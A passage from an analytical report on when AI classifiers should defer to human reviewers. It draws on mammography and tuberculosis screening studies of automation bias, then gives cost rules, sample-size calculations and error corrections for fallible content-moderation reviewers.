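Here C is the share of all diseased cases that have this score and that clinicians catch, and F is the share of all healthy cases that have this score and that clinicians wrongly flag. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC defers if the result is positive.

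Suppose that the cancers clinicians catch within a narrow range of scores make up 2% of all cancers, and the healthy women they wrongly flag there make up 1% of all healthy women. With equal weights, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so CoDoC defers. With w = 0.3, it is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so the AI's verdict stands. Where the AI's verdict is "disease", the advantage is the weighted share of false alarms that clinicians would clear, minus the weighted share of cases they would miss.

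Cancers are rare, so a small set of past cases contains few of them at any one score. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid fitting its rule to a handful of patients. Smoothing worked better than a plain search for the best thresholds when there were few past cases, but made almost no difference when there were many.

The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in percent, in four of the tests.

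| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, UK, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| Breast cancer, US, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3's AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5's AI | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

In the UK test, false alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The UK sensitivities are low because they count any cancer found within 39 months, including some that nobody could have seen at the time. In the US test, clinicians read about half of the scans. The US sensitivities are imprecise because the test set held only about 30 cancers. Clinicians and CoDoC each missed one, which gives 96.7%.

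The workload savings also depend on how large a loss of accuracy counts as acceptable. CoDoC could replace the UK's two readers with one who read only 15% of scans, with slightly higher specificity. But sensitivity would fall from 67.6% to 64.4%, so about 13 more of the 414 cancers would be missed. Dvijotham and colleagues' statistical tests treated results up to 5 percentage points lower as no worse.

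The tuberculosis tests used chest X-rays from Dhaka, with a molecular test of sputum as the reference. All five commercial AIs were more accurate than the radiologists, yet deferral still improved three of them. It did not significantly improve the two strongest.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They let CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test data, which inflates the result, but it still barely beat the AI alone. The scores did not separate the X-rays on which radiologists were better from the rest, so no rule based on the scores would have been worth using.

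### Readings made before there was anything to defer

The clinicians read the scans without any involvement from CoDoC. The UK readings came from routine screening between 2012 and 2015, and the researchers looked up what the clinicians had decided about each scan that CoDoC would have deferred. This amounts to blind review, because the difficult scans were mixed in with ordinary ones and the clinicians didn't know which ones CoDoC would defer. It is good evidence that specialists can be more accurate than an AI on the scans it should defer.

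It leaves open how clinicians would read scans if the deferral were real. In the wildlife experiment, a notice alone changed people's accuracy by 3.5 points. Clinicians who received only the deferred third of scans would also see a smaller share of easy cases and might have more time for each scan. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can measure such effects.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar system using old German readings. Their AI was less accurate than the average radiologist when it judged every mammogram. When it decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists read the rest, the combination was 2.6 percentage points more sensitive and 1.0 point more specific than the average radiologist at two new sites. But the researchers assumed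 that radiologists would accept every confident prediction, including warnings of possible cancer. Radiologists using a later version of the system in practice rejected about half of the warnings they saw.

### Does experience protect radiologists from wrong suggestions?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

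| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience mattered a great deal when the AI's suggestion was wrong but little when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

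Since 28 of the 40 suggestions (70%) were right, these figures imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced. The first two groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, and the most experienced group would have been only about one percentage point less accurate.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. It compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read regardless of the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

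*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. Of the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

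Those were all false alarms, and specialists may be more vulnerable when the AI marks nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from July 2026, describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They lost nearly half of the cancers they had found on their own, a much larger proportional loss than wrong predictions caused in the wildlife experiment.

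The same readers became more accurate on the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The AI displayed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Both changes could also have occurred because readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Eye-tracking gives some support to automation bias, since readers looked less closely at the missed cancers when they had the AI's help, but the differences were tiny.

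### Trials in which AI sorted mammograms for human reading

In the largest real-world study, radiologists judged each mammogram before seeing any alert from the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and left most of the rest untagged. It issued an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%, but only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

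Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used it. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI, and some switched it off for mammograms without a "normal" tag. The rates of 6.7 and 5.7 are adjusted for this, and the unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0.

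A good part of the benefit came from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. They were much more willing to revise their first answer than the veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs. It will take years of follow-up to know whether they were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

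In Eisemann and colleagues' data, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with the AI's help and 12.5 without it when the AI had not tagged the mammogram as normal. When it had, they found 0.13 per 1,000 with its help and 0.23 without. The lower rate with the AI's help may mean that the normal tag made radiologists less careful, but this difference is based on 45 cancers and is not adjusted for which radiologists used the AI. Radiologists with and without the AI also sent about 5% of the mammograms tagged as normal to a conference of colleagues, which suggests they were similarly vigilant. Even if the loss is real, it is far smaller than the gain from the AI's alerts.

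A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% less reading.

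The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening is useful only if they would have caused trouble later. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post notes that the AI also highlighted suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sending the riskiest cases to two readers.

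*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study that hid the AI's output until the normal reading was over. If the AI flagged a woman whom the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the AI's marks on screen. They did this for 1,345 of 10,889 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine reading had found. Routine readers had already referred four of those 11 cases for a final ruling and cleared them.

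The senior readers rejected 96% of the AI's flags, most of them in under 30 seconds. For just over half of the rejections, the reason they gave was that an earlier mammogram showed the same feature unchanged. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, so the readers had information it lacked.

### When almost every escalated case is healthy

Specialists who are used to false alarms can also dismiss correct ones. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. An AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of specialists made the final decision on cases that needed one. They could see the first reader's decision and the AI's. In the table, a case counts as flagged before review if either the first reader or the AI recalled the woman.

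| Group | Number of women | Flagged before review | Flagged after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The AI flagged many cancers years before anyone diagnosed them, and the reviewers dismissed most of those flags. After review, the AI workflow was about as accurate as ordinary double reading, but its advantage in early detection almost disappeared.

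The reviewers' task was hard because, across both workflows, only about one in 15 of the cases they received was a cancer. When they overruled an AI recall, they were right 2,307 times (96%) and wrong 93 times, but those 93 missed cancers were 13% of all the cancers in the study. Accepting every AI flag would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer recalled. Some of those recalls would not have led to a diagnosis, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location.

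Earlier mammograms seem to have misled reviewers in some of these cases. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 wrongly dismissed cancers, compared with about half of all cases reviewed in the AI workflow. Warren and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have dismissed some flags because they saw no change since the previous screening. The Scottish readers gave the same reason for most of their rejections, but without follow-up nobody can tell how many of those rejections were also mistakes.

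Overall accuracy is almost useless when positives are this rare. In the London study, it was about 96% after review, but a rule that recalled nobody would have scored 98.4% and missed every cancer. The escalation gain has the same weakness because it gives every label equal weight. A better approach is to apply the formula to positive and negative items separately:

gain in sensitivity = e₁ × (h₁ − a₁)

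where e₁ is the share of positive items that the AI escalates, and h₁ and a₁ are the reviewers' and the AI's accuracy on those items. The same formula for negative items gives the gain in specificity. A team can then decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more positive.

Laboratory studies of radiologists usually include a far higher share of cases with disease than screening does. Two-thirds of the cases in the Nottingham experiment were cancers, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one cancer for every healthy case. Readers who expect cancer in every second scan may search differently from those who expect it in one of 150, and the galaxy experiment showed that the mix of items alone can shift accuracy by about 10 points. Frequent false alarms could also explain why the Scottish and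 London specialists were quick to overrule the AI, while radiologists in experiments readily followed wrong suggestions.

### Which findings apply to reviewing AI outputs

A team can apply the check that showed the limits of deferral for tuberculosis to any AI judge. The team takes items that have the judge's confidence, a blind human label and a trusted ruling, and searches for the deferral rule that works best on them. Because the rule is chosen and tested on the same items, the result will be too optimistic. If even that rule barely beats the judge alone, escalating by confidence won't be worthwhile.

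The trusted ruling is the hardest part to obtain, because most labelling work has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the answer. Even medical outcomes are incomplete. Women whom readers recall for more tests get an answer within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Similarly, a labelling team that double-checks only the items reviewers flagged won't find the errors in the items they didn't flag.

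Reviewers looking for dangerous instructions among thousands of harmless answers may find them as rarely as a radiologist finds disease, and could become just as quick to dismiss a judge's warnings. The London results have little bearing on reviewers who choose the better of two answers, because those reviewers have no rare class to miss.

Liability may also make radiologists more careful than other reviewers. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that doctors have no general legal duty to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average, so they remain responsible for using their own judgment. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that feeling accountable for one's decisions can reduce automation bias. But in the mammography experiments with planted or mistaken suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answer, so in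 that respect the radiologists' task was more like labelling chatbot answers than like their clinical work.

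## What a fallible reviewer costs in content moderation, and how to measure one

Content moderators decide whether posts, videos and advertisements break a platform's rules. They work much faster than radiologists, and they have no later test, like a biopsy, to show whether they were right. Yet some cost calculations for moderation pipelines treat every human decision as correct. When reviewers' mistakes are included, a pipeline that seems to avoid most of the cost of AI errors may avoid very little of it. To include them, a team needs to know how accurate reviewers are on the escalated items, which it can estimate with a few hundred expert labels.

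### A cost rule that assumes perfect reviewers

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is right. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model answered "inconclusive" because of missing evidence or a gap in the policy. The pipeline uses this prediction as its confidence score.

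On English texts, the new score ranked a wrong verdict by GPT-4o-mini below a right one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best ordinary confidence measure. The results were mixed on videos in 12 languages, where the new score was worse than the ordinary measures for some models.

To set the threshold, Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on moderators' time and pay, and the cost of a misclassification on the customers a company might lose. In their experiments, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a misclassification. Their formula counts every escalated error as caught and includes no cost for correct verdicts that reviewers overturn.

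*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a model of content review at Meta that also assumes the reviewer always sees a post's true severity.

### The rule with reviewers who make mistakes

Let p be the probability that the judge's verdict is wrong, h the reviewer's accuracy on the item, and r the cost of a review divided by the cost of a misclassification. Accepting the verdict costs p on average. Escalating it costs r for the review plus 1 − h for the reviewer's own mistakes. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

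p > r + (1 − h).

With r = 0.64 and a perfect reviewer, an item is worth escalating only if the judge's verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If the reviewer is 70% accurate, the threshold rises to 94%. If the reviewer is less than 64% accurate, no item is worth escalating, because even a verdict that is certainly wrong costs less than the review plus the reviewer's likely mistakes.

But if there are only two labels and p is well calibrated, a team can reverse the verdict whenever p is above one half, which takes less work than having someone review it. Reversing a verdict that is 94% likely to be wrong gives one that is 94% likely to be right.

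Escalation must therefore beat both keeping the verdict and reversing it, so the smaller of p and 1 − p has to exceed r + (1 − h). The smaller is at most 0.5, so at a review cost of 0.64 even a perfect reviewer isn't worth using. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version of this rule, which dates back to Chow. If declining to classify an item costs c, the classifier should decline only when the probability of the positive label is between c and 1 − c, a range that disappears once c exceeds 0.5. With a fallible reviewer, c becomes r + (1 − h).

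The table compares Bachar and colleagues' review cost with a much lower one.

| Reviewer's accuracy on the item | Escalate if p is (review costs 0.64, no reversal) | Escalate if p is (review costs 0.10, two labels, reversal allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 90% | above 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 80% | above 0.84 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 70% | above 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 60% | never | never |

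A verdict can't always be reversed, because "inconclusive" has no opposite and a more detailed set of labels may offer several alternatives. The predicted probabilities also have to be accurate on live traffic. Bachar and colleagues removed many correct verdicts from their data before training, which could make errors look more common than they are in practice.

The right value of r also varies because, as Bachar and colleagues acknowledge, real costs depend on how severe an error is and who reviews the case. If missing a threat of violence costs as much as 100 reviews, r is 0.01, and a 70%-accurate reviewer is worth using whenever p is between 0.31 and 0.69. At that ratio, whether a reviewer is worth using depends far more on their accuracy than on the price of the review.

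### How much of the reported saving remains

Bachar and colleagues' formula also counts each avoided error twice. It adds the cost of a misclassification when a wrong verdict is accepted, and subtracts that same cost from the review cost when a wrong verdict is escalated. The formula therefore makes escalation look worthwhile whenever p is above 0.32, half the correct threshold.

This makes a large difference to the results. For GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, the reported cost was $127 with no escalation and $38 with the new score. The test set had 150 wrong verdicts. The reported accuracy scores imply that the pipeline escalated 105 of them, along with 43 correct ones, and accepted the other 45 errors. The table shows the cost recalculated with each error counted once, in units of one misclassification's cost.

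| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 150 |
| Escalate 148, reviewers 100% accurate | about 140 |
| Escalate 148, reviewers 90% accurate | about 155 |
| Escalate 148, reviewers 70% accurate | about 184 |

Even with perfect reviewers, the saving falls from 70% to about 7%, and it disappears if they are less than about 93% accurate on the escalated items. If all 148 verdicts had been reversible, reversing them would have left 88 errors without any human review. But some were probably "inconclusive" answers, which can't be reversed, so the real number of errors would be higher.

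Bachar and colleagues also report costs for other values of r, but these don't fit their formula. The formula's cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive, while the reported figures for GPT-4o-mini fall from 78 to 38 and then rise to 178.

Predicting errors is still useful, especially at a lower review cost, and so is distinguishing between the two "inconclusive" answers. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to update the guidelines. In cases with policy gaps, as in the code-review cases that lacked a rule, h is likely to be low however skilled the reviewer is.

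### How accurate is one trained moderator?

Two studies from Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, compare single moderators with policy experts. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) scored one trained professional reviewer against expert-adjudicated labels. Using the majority vote of three such reviewers instead of one raised F1 by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in another. The majority vote caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms.

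Dobi and colleagues report results only as differences from the single reviewer, which don't show how accurate that reviewer was. But Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, published enough differences on adult content to work it out. One AI model's miss rate was 22.6 points lower than the single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of violations. The differences in precision, recall and false alarms across all the models are consistent with one another only if the single reviewer caught about 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the permitted items. One reviewer was therefore about 80% accurate, and the majority vote of three was about 84% accurate.

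Three reviewers with those error rates would have gained about 9 points if they had made their mistakes independently. They gained only 3.6, so trained moderators, like the crowd fact-checkers, seem to make many of the same mistakes. The team has to pay for about 56 extra reviews to correct one more label. Using three reviewers on every item is therefore worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 2% of what a mistake costs.

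A single reviewer mislabels about one item in five on content like this. GPT-5 with a balanced prompt was 0.9 points more accurate than the single reviewer on the same items, so sending every item to a single reviewer would have made the labels slightly less accurate. Sending only the items the model was least certain about could still have helped, but neither study reports human accuracy on those items.

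Tian and colleagues included many rare and borderline items in the test set, and the published differences imply that about 58% of the items were violations. The set is neither a random sample of Pinterest's content nor a set of escalated cases. Reviewers might do better on ordinary content, and either better or worse on the items a particular judge escalates.

Adding reviewers only to cases where they are likely to disagree takes less work than adding them to every case. *Venire* (2024) uses machine learning to send such cases to a panel of volunteer moderators. In interviews, moderators expected panels to make decisions more consistent but slower, and thought the workload would be manageable if disagreements were rare. Some doubted that moderators would know when to ask for a panel, which is a reason to let a model choose the cases. But this approach won't help with mistakes that nearly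 every reviewer makes, because reviewers agree on those cases. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement with low accuracy as a sign that reviewers need retraining, and low agreement as a sign that the policy is unclear or the training has failed.

### Speed and volume

Commercial moderators often have only seconds for each decision. In an interview study described by the University of Queensland (2025), moderators in India typically received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They commonly chose whichever decision would take the least time. In an NRI Affairs article about the research, one moderator said they would never recommend making a post less visible, because that took longer.

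Time limits probably hurt most on escalated items. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) analysed how long 1,854 people took to decide which of two posts was more likely to break a policy, and found that harder decisions took longer. A quota based on the average item therefore gives reviewers too little time for a queue of hard ones.

Time pressure can also make people rely more on an AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended a wrong or second-best medicine 40% of the time. People who saw the recommendation before answering followed bad ones significantly more often when a timer was running (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, they also followed bad recommendations more often than people who had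 answered before seeing the AI's choice.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, the increase was smaller (from 51% to 56%) and not significant. People without AI help worked a third faster under pressure and were no less accurate (59% compared with 58%). The suggested time was a minute per puzzle, though, much longer than a moderator gets. None of these studies measured how moderators' accuracy changes with the time they have, so the evidence against high quotas is still indirect.

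When volume is high, each review also takes time from another post, which then goes unreviewed. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. With the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported, the reviews prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews per post to reduce human error, but a fixed staff that reviews each post three times can cover only a third as many posts.

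### Measuring reviewers on escalated items

The accuracy scores that many moderators already have may not measure how often they are right. According to The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, moderators are expected to be "accurate" 95% of the time, which means agreeing with a manager or another quality assessor. If the assessor is right on only 80% of hard yes-or-no cases, a moderator who meets the target on those cases is right on 75% to 85% of them.

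A better test has four parts:

1. Draw the test items at random from the escalated set and mix them into the normal queue, unmarked, so that reviewers work at their usual speed. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, warn that picking items with an error-detection program can bias the estimate, even though it finds more mistakes.
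2. Have experts label the items without seeing the reviewer's answer or the judge's verdict. Ideally, two experts work separately and then settle their differences. They should be able to mark an item as undecidable, and the team should report how many they mark.
3. Hide the judge's verdict from reviewers on a random share of the items, to check whether seeing it helps or misleads them.
4. Have people review part of the queue again without seeing the first answer. A second reviewer shows how much the label depends on who gave it, and the same reviewer a few weeks later shows how consistent one person is. Neither shows who is right, but this is cheap enough to do every week, and a sudden change can prompt a new expert audit.

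A team that escalates items for different reasons, such as low confidence and user complaints, should sample each group in proportion to its size or reweight the results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when the sample followed the groups' sizes and 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels.

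### How many items to test

For an accuracy of h and a 95% margin of error of m, the number of items needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / m².

If reviewers are about 70% accurate and the team wants to know their accuracy to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 323 items (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025). A margin of 3 points takes about 900 items, and a margin of 10 takes about 80. If the whole escalated set has only 1,000 items, about 245 are enough for a 5-point margin, because the sample covers about a quarter of the set. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact calculation instead of this approximation, particularly when errors are rare or the sample is a large share of the batch.

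The 323 items give one figure for the reviewers as a group. If ten reviewers label about 32 items each, the margin of error for any one of them is about 16 points, which is too wide to rank them. If a fifth of the items are violations, the margin for the share of violations the group catches is about 11 points.

Comparisons need more items too. Suppose the judge is 60% accurate and the reviewers are 70% accurate on the same 323 yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. The margin on the 10-point difference is about 7 points, so the audit would show that the reviewers are better but not by how much. To have an 80% chance of detecting that seeing the judge's verdict lowers reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 60%, the team needs about 350 items with the verdict shown and 350 without. Detecting a drop to 65% takes nearly 1,400 items in each group.

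Sometimes a team only needs to know whether its reviewers are good enough. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which an inspector checks a sample and rejects the whole batch if the sample has too many faults. In their analysis, this method needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate. Suppose a team would accept reviewers who are 80% accurate but not reviewers who are 70% accurate. If it checks about 210 items and rejects any group with more than 52 errors, it has about a 5% chance of rejecting the 80% group and a 5% chance of accepting the 70% group. In a two-stage version, an expert checks a smaller sample first and continues only if the result is unclear.

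### Correcting a pass rate for human error

Once a team knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the totals they produce, even though it can't tell which individual labels are wrong. Choi and colleagues give the method for a pass rate, such as the share of chatbot answers that reviewers call correct. Let s be the share of correct answers that reviewers pass and f the share of incorrect answers that they pass. Then

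true share correct = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose reviewers pass 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and they pass 66% of the answers in an escalated set. The true share of correct answers in that set is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. Without this correction, the team would overstate the chatbot's accuracy on it by 6 percentage points.

The corrected figure is less precise than the original 66%. With 323 reviewed answers, the 66% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Dividing by 0.6 widens the margin to about 9 points, even if s and f are known exactly. If the team estimated s and f from 160 correct and 160 incorrect answers labelled by experts, the margin is about 11 points. Reviewing more answers would not bring it below about 7 points, because s and f would still be uncertain.

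The values of s and f must come from items like the ones being corrected. If the same reviewers pass 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones on ordinary items, using those rates on the escalated set gives 66% and leaves the original error in place. Dobi and colleagues found the same problem with AI labels. A convenient test set gives the wrong correction when error rates vary with an item's risk or popularity, so they draw their validation items from the same sampling process as the data.

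False alarms matter most when violations are rare. In Dobi and colleagues' example, 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of all the flags are false. A reviewer who is right about 99.9% of permitted content would therefore make violations look about twice as common as they are. To measure such a small error rate, a team needs expert labels on many permitted items.

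### How reviewers' mistakes distort the judge's calibration

Teams often use human labels to test the judge and decide which of its verdicts to trust. If they treat those labels as the truth, they count the reviewers' mistakes as the judge's. In the same set, 60% of the answers are correct. If a judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, and the judge and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the team would see the following.

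| | True value | Measured against the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 90% | 77% |
| Incorrect answers that the judge passes | 20% | 32% |
| Judge's accuracy | 86% | 74% |

The reviewers are only 82% accurate, so the judge is better than they are, but the comparison makes it look worse.

This can lead a team to escalate far too much. Suppose reviewers are 80% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers. Verdicts that are right 95% of the time will match the reviewers only 77% of the time, and even perfect verdicts will match only 80%. A team that keeps only verdicts with at least 90% agreement would send every case to reviewers who are less accurate than the judge.

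Choi and colleagues show how to undo the distortion if s and f are known. Let x be the share of all answers that are correct and passed by the judge, and y the share that are incorrect and passed by the judge. In the example, the judge and the reviewer both pass 51% of the answers, and the judge passes another 11% that the reviewer rejects. So

0.9 × x + 0.3 × y = 0.51

0.1 × x + 0.7 × y = 0.11.

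The solution is x = 0.54 and y = 0.08. Dividing x by 0.6, the share of answers that are correct, and y by 0.4, the share that are incorrect, gives the judge's true rates, 90% and 20%.

The method depends on the judge and the reviewers making independent mistakes, which is doubtful on escalated items. If reviewers pass every incorrect answer that the judge passes, the same calculation gives the judge a pass rate of 106% on correct answers, which is impossible, so the team would at least notice the problem. If they share fewer mistakes, the result could look plausible and still overstate the judge's accuracy. Choi and colleagues derived these corrections mathematically and ran their experiments on exam questions with known answers, so they did not test the corrections on real reviewers.

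Blind review removes one cause of shared mistakes, but the judge and the reviewer can still both get the same hard items wrong. Scoring the judge directly against the expert labels from the audit is safer. Without expert labels or repeated reviews, one human label per item generally isn't enough to measure the accuracy of either the judge or the reviewer.
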